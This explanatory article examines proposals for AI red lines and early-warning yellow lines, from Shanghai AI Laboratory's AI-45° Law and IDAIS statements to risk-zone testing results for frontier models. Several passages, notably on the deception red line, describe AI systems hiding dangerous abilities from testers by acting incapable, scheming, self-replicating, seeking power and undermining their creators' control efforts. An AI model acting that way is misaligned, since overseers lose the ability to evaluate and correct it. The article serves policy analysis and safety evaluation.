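# Defining red lines and early-warning yellow lines for catastrophic AI risk

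## What Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed in 2024

A red line is a limit that the development of advanced artificial intelligence, or a single AI system, must not cross because the results could be catastrophic or irreversible. A yellow line is an earlier threshold. A system that reaches it may be close to a red line, so its developer must from then on test it more strictly and strengthen its safeguards. Four researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, presented both kinds of line together in a position paper in December 2024. They took the red lines from a statement that scientists had signed in Beijing in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers.

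The yellow line is needed because developers who discover a red line by crossing it may be unable to undo the harm. The warning has to come while they can still hold the system back, and it has to be based on something testers can measure beforehand.

The usual tool is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word broadly, for systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or likely effects, before or after its release. The models tested are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Because that boundary moves every few months, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does not tie the term to a fixed model size or amount of computing power. It treats catastrophic and existential risks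 as one class, defined as risks of widespread harm that is hard to reverse and that could threaten humanity's long-term survival. Its main examples are loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. For these risks, the conference recommends testing before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance, though it acknowledges that the conditions that might trigger such harms remain poorly understood.

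Shanghai AI Laboratory builds and tests models. Its safety-testing platform had evaluated nearly a hundred large models by August 2025, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented the principle behind the two lines at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Five months later, Zhou and three colleagues, Yang Chao, Lu Chaochao and Wang Yingchun, included it in the position paper. They argued that safety techniques and warnings of extreme risk had both multiplied, but nobody had offered comprehensive guidance on balancing safety against capability. The paper also contains a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which sorts research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks) into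 layers of approximate alignment, intervention and reflection.

### The AI-45° Law

The principle is called the AI-45° Law, where "law" means a rule to follow rather than a pattern observed in AI development.

The law can be shown on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Each model is a point, and a series of models forms a path. Along the 45-degree diagonal from the origin, every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Under the law, AI development should stay roughly on this diagonal over the long run.

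In the speech reported by Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both clever and trustworthy", in the Xinmin Evening News), Zhou allowed short-term swings to either side of the diagonal but no long stay on either side. He ruled out a long stay above it because too much caution would hold back development and industrial use. Neither the speech nor the position paper specifies how long a swing may last. In *R²AI*, a later position paper with Lu and Zhou among its five authors, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that a persistent dip below the diagonal raises the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning that a system acts against human intentions with disastrous results. A persistent rise above it, they write, may stall innovation. The first outcome is much worse, so a rule that weighed the two by their consequences would favour staying above the diagonal. Zhou did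 speak of putting safety first, which is a little hard to reconcile with a line drawn exactly in the middle.

Zhou argued that AI has long been well below the diagonal, with capability growing exponentially while safety work (attack testing, labels, guardrails, measurement) remained scattered and came after the fact. Zhou blamed unequal investment, saying that safety research had less talent, computing power and commercial drive, and was less systematic. The position paper also says that safety lags far behind capability.

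Sun and colleagues at the laboratory later plotted leading models using data from an outside website and found capability scores well above safety scores across the major developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that in tests of biological risk, the most capable models often had the lower safety scores. The laboratory has also tried to show that safety need not lag behind capability. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model whose training first raised general ability and then rewarded safety and ability together. Both improved. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI that acts in places such as laboratories and power plants, adopts the law with the same allowance for short-term swings.

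### Where the red and yellow lines lie

The four authors place the red lines in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. These lines mark irreversible and catastrophic outcomes. Their content comes from the Beijing statement, which covers dangers such as autonomous replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. The red lines come with no graded duties, only the instruction to stay out of that region.

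The yellow line is a level of capability that indicates a model is approaching a red line. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter assurance, meaning stronger grounds for believing that they will not cross a red line.

Suppose, for example, that both axes run from 0 to 100 and the yellow line is at a capability score of 60.

| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Points below the diagonal | Past the yellow line? |
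|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | No |
| B | 80 | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 50 | 5 | 45 | No |

Models A and B have the same safety score, and B is closer to the red region only because it is far more capable. The graph is most useful for showing that a developer's models can become dangerous if their capability increases and their safety doesn't.

Model C lies exactly on the diagonal but still requires the stricter assurance. This is reasonable because a safety score of 80 is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and at that level of capability a mistaken score could do great harm. The treatment of Model D is harder to justify. It is almost as far below the diagonal as B but does not trigger a warning, because the yellow line depends on capability alone. This is defensible if a model with a capability of 50 is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever its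 safety, but not if the line should have been set lower than 60.

Nine months after the position paper, Sun and colleagues defined the yellow line differently, as an early warning "when capability begins to outpace safety". Under this definition, model D now sets off the warning because its capability far exceeds its safety, and model C no longer does. Testers also need trustworthy scores for both capability and safety, on comparable scales, whereas a yellow line set at a capability level requires only a capability test, which they can run before knowing anything about the model's safeguards.

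### Axes without a scale

Every number in the table is invented because the position paper gives no units for either axis, no scale, and no position for the red or yellow line.

The 45-degree angle depends on the scales used to score safety and capability. A model with a capability of 60 that scores 40 out of 100 on a safety test lies below the diagonal. If the same test is marked out of 200, the model scores 80 and lies above it. Doubling the safety scale turns a 45-degree path into one of about 63 degrees, with no change in any model. The demand that safety advance at the same rate as capability therefore has no definite meaning until somebody decides how much safety corresponds to one point of capability. The plot of real models by Sun and colleagues has the same weakness, because a capability score above a safety score shows an imbalance only if the two scores are in comparable units.

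Safety is the harder axis to measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The three tests with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models in different orders. One of the 18, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, answered 30.4 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA, a hard science test. Its safety score was 89 out of 100 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and 32 on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to instructions planted by an attacker. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents at work and picks out the unsafe ones, it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. If GPQA is taken as the measure of capability, the model is far above the diagonal on AgentHarm,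 almost on it on InjecAgent and far below it on R-Judge.

The high AgentHarm score may partly reflect weak capability. The score measures how little of the harmful task an agent completes and gives no separate credit for refusing, so an incompetent agent can look safe, and the safety axis partly measures capability. R-Judge is flawed in a different way, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.690, better than five of the 21 real models with valid results. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test. They do not call any of the tests invalid, since each measures a different behaviour and some disagreement is to be expected. But they object to using one score as a substitute for another, which a graph with a single vertical axis labelled "safety" encourages.

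### What came from Venice, and what did not

The position paper cites a direct precursor of the yellow line, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of the third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice in September 2024. Early-warning thresholds were a session topic there. Three of the position paper's four authors had direct connections to the meeting. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists Yang and Lu among the signatories, and Zhou gave a report at the meeting, according to Xinhua Silk Road.

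The IDAIS signatories define an early-warning threshold as a level of capability at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". Developers need only limited testing below the threshold and more rigorous assurance above it. The position paper adopted the same capability measure, purpose and two tiers of duty. The signatories also presented the scheme as a way to harmonise some AI companies' existing voluntary safety policies.

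The colour yellow and the graph were new. The Venice text has no safety axis or diagonal, and no rule about the relative pace of safety and capability. Its signatories held that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. They therefore said a developer should submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe, rather than treat safety as a score. The official text calls for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The version that Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema magazine, calls instead for a transparent, explainable demonstration that the probability of harm is low.

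The signatories also proposed that independent auditors examine models before deployment, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Once a model crossed an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release.

The yellow-line passage of the position paper omits the safety case, the audits and the state's power to withhold approval, although the paper proposes its own governance measures elsewhere. Under the Venice plan, a warning could require model B's developer to stop training until outside experts were satisfied. The yellow-line passage alone requires "stricter assurance" from the developer and does not specify who judges whether the assurance is strict enough.

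The Venice signatories call for further scientific consensus on risks and red lines. The four Shanghai authors likewise want scientists to agree on the thresholds, but they offer no method for reaching agreement. Such a method would have to settle which tests count and what score on them indicates danger. The second question is harder because benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". Scientists would also have to agree on the distance between the yellow and red lines. If one generation of models has a capability of 55 and the next reaches 85, a yellow line at 60 gives no warning before a red line at 80, because the new models cross both at once. The distance between the lines has to be larger than the capability gain from a single training run. That gain depends on the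 pace of AI progress, which neither document estimates in numbers.

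## The case for red lines as prohibitions agreed between states

The red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory drew on a graph were first written down by scientists who wanted governments to enforce them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the Beijing meeting, proposes red lines as a way for states to coordinate. On this view a red line is a ban, comparable to the ban on chemical weapons, and a system that crosses it is unacceptable however well it does on other safety tests.

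The argument for bans starts from irreversible harms. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm and are little use once people have permanently lost control of a system, so the rule has to apply before release. It also has to apply across borders, because an engineered pandemic would spread beyond the country with lax rules, and a government that restrains its own companies may only help foreign competitors take the lead. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes both points and warns of a "race to the bottom".

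Supporters add that rivals can accept bans meant to prevent catastrophe more easily than most other rules. The United States and China disagree about censorship and trade, but neither gains if AI helps a terrorist group develop a pathogen. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree.

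### The Beijing statement

IDAIS held its second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories listed by IDAIS include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Senior people from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance also signed, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

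The signatories cited the Cold War as a precedent, when scientists and governments worked together to help avert a thermonuclear catastrophe. That history is good evidence that bitter rivals can agree on limits when both fear the same disaster. It is a weaker precedent for enforcement, because inspectors could count missiles and watch enrichment plants, while anyone with a model's files can copy them.

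The statement contains five red lines, and the signatories expected to add more.

| Red line | Wording: no AI system should... | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | An action |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons | An effect on what people can do |
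| Cyberattacks | "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability |
| Deception | "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross another line | An ability |

A model crosses the replication, cyberattack and deception lines if it is able to do what they prohibit, even if it never does. This suits testing, because evaluators can look for an ability before release, but it is also very strict. A company that wants a model to find vulnerabilities in the company's own network needs much the same skill that the cyberattack line forbids. The statement also doesn't specify whether ability is judged with or without safeguards, which matters for a model that refuses every request to attack until somebody removes that safeguard. The replication line also covers a system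 that creates new AI systems at least as capable as itself.

The power-seeking line, by contrast, allows a model to be capable of amassing power so long as it doesn't do so, and no laboratory test can fully establish what a model will do in untried situations. The weapons line depends on comparing what people can do with the model to what the same people could have done without it. Its second half is awkwardly worded because the two treaties bind states, not software. Presumably the signatories meant that no system should help anyone violate the treaties.

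The qualifiers leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them. If a model raises a novice's chance of completing one step of a weapon design from 2 to 6 per cent, the chance has tripled but risen by only four percentage points, and the statement sets no threshold, relative or absolute, for a "substantial" change. An agent that rents extra servers to finish its user's job has increased its power, but perhaps not "unduly". A million-dollar loss is serious for a small firm but trivial for a large bank.

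The other four red lines depend on the deception line, because a model that can deceive its testers can hide that it has crossed them. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models can copy themselves, and that a test catches 9 of the 10 and never flags a harmless model. Only one of the 91 models that pass is dangerous. If all 10 can instead recognise the test and act incapable, all 100 models pass, including the 10 dangerous ones, and the regulator learns nothing from the test. Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge would fail in the same way. Deception is also the hardest of the five to check, because a model that deceives well enough will pass the deception test. The line covers only "consistently" misleading designers or regulators, so an occasional misleading answer or a lie to users would not breach it.

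### How the signatories would enforce the lines

Each government would immediately begin registering AI models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability, so it would know who was building the most advanced systems in its territory and could stop a dangerous one from spreading. Regulators in different countries would adopt matching requirements. An international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

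Restricting market access can put strong pressure on a small country that wants to sell AI abroad. Other countries seem less likely to shut out the United States or China, whose companies build most of the frontier models.

Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

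*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that developers probably cannot carry that burden for many systems built on large language models. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to offer high-confidence guarantees, and people keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards. The article still supports the requirement, noting that nuclear operators must prove an extremely low probability of failure before they start a plant, whether or not they yet know how to build one that reliable. Applied strictly to AI, the same rule would keep today's leading models off the market, which gives governments that count on those models for economic growth a strong reason to refuse it.

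### What makes a red line workable

In March 2025, a year after the Beijing meeting, Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council set out criteria for a good red line in the Forum's *AI red lines*. They wrote that a line should be clear (testers can define and measure the behaviour), obviously unacceptable to cross (a violation does severe harm and clearly offends social norms) and universal (it holds in every context and country, and at all times). It should also be demanding enough that a simple filter on a model's outputs would not satisfy it.

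The self-replication line does well by these criteria because copying is an identifiable event. Helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction is plainly unacceptable everywhere, but the nine writers admit that such advice is hard to define because its effectiveness depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A paragraph that is useless to a novice may give a trained microbiologist a missing step. The Beijing line on power-seeking does badly on clarity. The cyberattack line may fall short on universality because several governments run their own hacking operations and would like AI to help with them.

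The article on the OECD's site also distinguishes forbidden uses from forbidden behaviours, with surveillance as its example. A use ban allows a system to be capable of tracking people in public but punishes anyone who deploys it for that purpose. A behaviour ban requires the developer to build a system that will not track people, even when a user has a legitimate reason to ask. States can enforce use bans with ordinary penalties after a violation, but behaviour bans need checks before release, such as licensing or certification. The Beijing lines are mainly behaviour bans.

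The article suggests making a behaviour ban precise by starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. For power seeking, it proposes forbidding actions that give a system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An evaluator could at least look for such actions. But the new wording replaces one vague word, "unduly", with another, "substantially", and it would also forbid a system from renting servers on its owner's orders.

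### Does arms control show that vague bans can work?

Critics can fairly ask how anyone would enforce a ban whose key words are "unduly" and "serious". Supporters reply that arms control also began with broad prohibitions that states later made precise, but this is only partly true.

Chemical weapons are the best example of a broad ban that states later made precise. In 1925 states banned their use in war in a short protocol with no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force about seventy years later, in 1997, added lists of controlled chemicals and a verification body. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, that body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

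Biological weapons are a worse precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, without listing agents or amounts. The superpowers accepted this vague wording at the height of their rivalry, which supports the campaigners' case. But the treaty did not provide for inspectors, talks on a verification protocol broke down in 2001, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing.

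States are now trying to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reports that a UN expert group had from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, with the question of whether it would be legally binding left open. The group met for ten days in 2025, and states were still debating which weapons to prohibit and which to allow with restrictions. Broad wording can get rivals to sign, but making it enforceable has taken decades when that has happened at all, while new frontier models appear every few months.

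Better verification might shorten the wait. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, also wants independent checks and thinks scientists can work out which capabilities need testing. But Dong considers it naive to expect verification to remove politics from decisions about where to draw the red lines.

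### Later attempts to write the lines

IDAIS returned to red lines in July 2025, at a meeting in Shanghai that Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to host. The signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also called for developers to test and monitor advanced models before and after release, and for more research on systems that are safe by design. Most of the lines drawn up earlier in Beijing forbade abilities rather than actions. A very capable model can comply with a ban on actions, but its compliance is harder to establish in advance.

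The Shanghai signatories also wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, notes in its *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks largely in the future.

Two months later, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have them in operation with robust enforcement by then. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

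The campaign does not endorse any particular line, but its examples show how the Beijing wording could be made more precise. The cyberattack example covers autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, and the discovery and use of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Testers could test for these more easily than for "serious financial losses". The example would prohibit the uncontrolled release of such systems, whereas the Beijing line bans the ability itself. The replication example covers systems that can "significantly" improve themselves, which adds a vague word that is not in the Beijing text.

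In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries tried to name unacceptable risks at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a governance conference that met that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, sorts their answers into seven domains:

- large-scale manipulation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
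- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Participants agreed on domains more easily than on specific lines, none of which had full consensus. Some wanted to ban systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) in real time. Others pointed out that AI already helps to train and improve AI, so any limit on such a continuous process would look arbitrary. On weapons of mass destruction, several preferred to have courts apply the existing treaties to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. The list had also grown to include proposals well outside catastrophic risk, such as a ban on letting AI decide criminal sentences. That ban may be wise, but a country can adopt it alone, and every such addition gives governments something more to disagree about.

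Rather than wait for a treaty, the participants broadly favoured gradual steps such as safeguards in government purchasing, conditions on finance, and model laws that countries could adapt. They expected governments to avoid binding constraints for the time being. The Future Society helps to run the Global Call, so this sober assessment came from a group sympathetic to the campaign, less than three months after it began.

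### Where governments stand in December 2026

In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed on one clear limit, that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails on AI at their summit in 2026, and by September fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

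Xi also raised "loss of control" over AI in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 and called for an early-warning system. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about misaligned systems. Xiaomeng Lu adds that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. The version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework described in the article on the OECD's site is non-binding and recommends avoiding or strictly controlling high-risk applications, which is much weaker than an internationally agreed ban.

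Smaller powers have proposed more. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. A threshold that triggers a meeting is closer to a yellow line than to a prohibition. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The campaigners point out that coalitions of middle powers produced the 1997 treaty banning landmines without the largest military powers. That precedent helps less here, because most of the developers who could cross a red line work in the United States or China.

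At the end of September, American technology executives signed an accord to police themselves, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

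Many governments have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The campaigners had hoped the Dialogue would produce a list of clear and verifiable red lines.

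The Global Call's deadline is less than a month away, and there is no international agreement on AI red lines, let alone one in operation with robust enforcement. The campaign's list of next steps sets an easier target for the end of 2026, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that launches talks on a binding treaty. The September statement comes nearest to this, but it only asks states to consider a new body and does not open treaty talks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. If they keep to that timetable, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and it would not have to include any red lines.

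## The case for risk zones measured by tests

A laboratory can test models without waiting for a treaty, and a test score is easier to apply than a word such as "unduly". In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which turns the red and yellow lines into a procedure. Testers measure what a model can do, compare the scores with cut-offs, and place the model in a green, yellow or red zone for each kind of risk, with a different deployment rule for each zone.

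Risk zones are more practical than bans because they give a developer steps to take before a model becomes dangerous. Many of the tests are public, so other researchers can rerun them and dispute the results. The same tests also work on both Chinese and American models.

The framework's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the dangers into four domains. Misuse means outsiders exploit a model to do harm, and loss of control means a system operates outside anyone's control. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgement in places such as critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between widespread AI and existing institutions. The laboratory has tested for risks in every domain except accidents.

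### From a threat to a zone

The framework's E-T-C analysis describes each threat by its deployment environment, its threat source and the capability that enables it. Suppose a criminal with moderate technical knowledge wants to use a model to break into computers faster. The criminal is the threat source. The environment is the set-up in which the model works, including its tools and internet access. The capability is the security knowledge, coding and planning that the model needs to be of real help. The same model is less of a threat without tools or a network connection, and more of a threat when used by a state agency with its own store of undisclosed software flaws.

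Testers can then build a test that fits the description. For this threat, the laboratory gave each model a practice machine with security software and counted how many break-in puzzles it solved.

The laboratory did not use the three headings consistently. In its cyber tests, the attacker's skill is part of the "threat source". In its biology tests, attackers' skills and resources are part of the "environment", and the "threat source" is the kind of help that AI gives, such as making a known pathogen easier to obtain. Two teams following the method could therefore describe the same threat differently.

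The meaning of the lines also changed. In the 2024 position paper, a yellow line was a level of capability. In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the technical report that applies the framework, red lines are unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. For cyber offence, the unacceptable outcome is an AI system that can cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. The testers then chose benchmark scores to represent the scenarios, so a yellow line now consists of a threat scenario and a score that is supposed to show when the scenario has become plausible.

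A developer may deploy a green-zone model routinely but must keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, the developer must suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has adequately reduced the risk. The "and/or" leaves open whether a developer may keep training a red-zone model that it has not released.

### What the July 2025 tests found

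The laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
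| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Collusion has no risk zone because the laboratory classifies it as a systemic risk, which testers cannot assess from a single model's abilities.

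No model reached the red zone in any area, but cyber and persuasion had no red cut-off, so no score could have put a model in red in either area. The testers wrote that existing cyber benchmarks are not comprehensive or realistic enough to evaluate the red line, and that cybersecurity professionals should help make the final judgement. They also wrote that the danger of mass manipulation cannot be fully assessed from single conversations.

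The choice of models also matters. The 18 did not include Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent, and the laboratory noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently treated both as more serious biological risks.

### How a score became a zone

The main cyber test was CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Each model tried each puzzle once and could submit up to three answers. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 10 puzzles (25 per cent). The laboratory defines a model's safety score as 1 minus its success rate, so DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.75. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B solved none and scored 1.0. The yellow line is at 0.6, so a model crosses it by solving more than 16 puzzles.

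Ten successes in 40 single attempts is not much data. If one treats the puzzles as a random sample of such challenges, the 95 per cent confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's success rate runs from about 14 to 40 per cent, which reaches the yellow line. The margin was thinner on a second test, PACEbench, which uses more realistic attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a safety score of 0.583 against a yellow line of 0.5. The testers concluded that every model was on the safe side, but added that they could not rule out that frontier models had crossed the lines. They recommended extra safeguards for models close to them.

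They also did not explain why solving 40 per cent of the puzzles, rather than 30 or 50, is the point at which a criminal gets dangerous help. They based the proposed cut-off on their own results, and a line drawn after the scores are known can easily end up just above the best current model's score.

The yellow line for persuasion is a success rate of 60 per cent. The laboratory recruited 8,913 people to discuss subjects such as nuclear energy and gene editing with models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the discussion, and any shift in the intended direction, even from 3 to 4, counted as a success. Of the nine models with published results, only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the line, at 63.1 per cent.

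Most models are in the yellow zone because they were good at persuading another AI model. When the laboratory used o4-mini in place of the human participants, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 93.7 per cent of conversations, and eight of the ten models tested succeeded in more than 60 per cent. But the testers found AI models easier to persuade than people and warned against using them as direct stand-ins. If only the results with human participants counted, just one model would be in the yellow zone.

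The biology cut-offs have a clearer basis. For troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the yellow line is the average error rate of human experts on two tests, 41.3 per cent. This is a sensible warning because a model as good as an expert could help a less skilled person get past the practical failures that stop most attempts. The best model, o4-mini, averaged about 45 per cent. The testers had made little effort to draw out the models' full ability, so they thought a more determined user might already get a model past the line. But they also cited earlier studies in which models did well on a test of weapons-related knowledge but gave people no significant advantage over an internet search.

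The score for hazardous biological knowledge is harder to defend. It is the average of four numbers: the share of wrong answers on each of two knowledge tests, and the share of dangerous requests refused on each of two others. The yellow line comes from an expert's 60.5 per cent on one knowledge test, an assumed 80 per cent on the other, and 80 per cent refusals on both of the rest:

(0.395 + 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 4 ≈ 0.55

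By this formula, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 0.57 and stays above the line. OpenAI's o4-mini scores 0.49 and falls below it, although it refused every request in one of the two sets. A model that answers every knowledge question correctly and refuses every dangerous request would score (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50, which is yellow, and it could not return to green by improving its refusals because they are already perfect. A model that gets every question wrong and refuses nothing would also score 0.50, so the two would count as equally safe.

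### A safety score that must fall as skill rises

A more basic problem with the cyber score is that it equals 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of puzzles a model solves, so every gain in hacking skill lowers the safety score by the same amount. On a graph with hacking skill on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, all models lie on a line that slopes down at 45 degrees. Under the AI-45° Law, models should instead follow a path that slopes up at 45 degrees. The two lines meet only where a model solves half the puzzles and has a safety score of 0.5, which is already past the yellow line.

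The laboratory's own graphs use a broader measure of capability, which combines general benchmarks with tests of cybersecurity knowledge, so the points scatter. Safety scores still fall as capability rises, and the testers concluded that models face an "inherent trade-off" between capability and safety in these puzzles. Much of that trade-off comes from how safety is defined, because general ability helps a model solve puzzles and each solved puzzle lowers its safety score.

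The score is still useful as a warning, because 1 − *h* is an inverted capability score. But like the AgentHarm score, it cannot distinguish refusal from incompetence, and it misses safeguards outside the model, such as identity checks on users or monitoring for misuse. It is therefore a poor guide to what should happen next. Under the rules, the developer of a yellow-zone model is supposed to strengthen its safeguards, but many of the safeguards it could add would not change the score.

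The honesty results show that a developer can, in principle, raise capability and safety together. The laboratory used MASK, a test that asks a model a factual question neutrally, then pressures it to give a false answer and checks whether its answer changes. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest honesty score, 93.5 per cent, and was among the most accurate on the facts, at 85.4 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the facts than the 8B version, but both scored 56 per cent for honesty. Nothing in the definition of the honesty score makes it fall as a model becomes more capable.

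### Version 1.5 and the missing zones

In February 2026 the laboratory updated five of the seven areas in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, using 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It left out collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry, where it had been unable to rule out yellow. One reason for the update was an estimate by METR, an American evaluation group, that the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time doubles about every seven months, which is also roughly the time between the two editions.

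The 2026 summary table omits the column of zones that appeared in the 2025 table. The 2026 abstract and introduction don't assign zones either, or explain the change. To find out which zones the newer models fall in, a reader has to apply the old cut-offs to the new scores.

Persuasion results are easy to judge against the 60 per cent line. According to the laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the models tested changed another model's stated attitude in 82.2 to 98.8 per cent of attempts, so all of them were far past the line. The objection to using AI models in place of people still applies.

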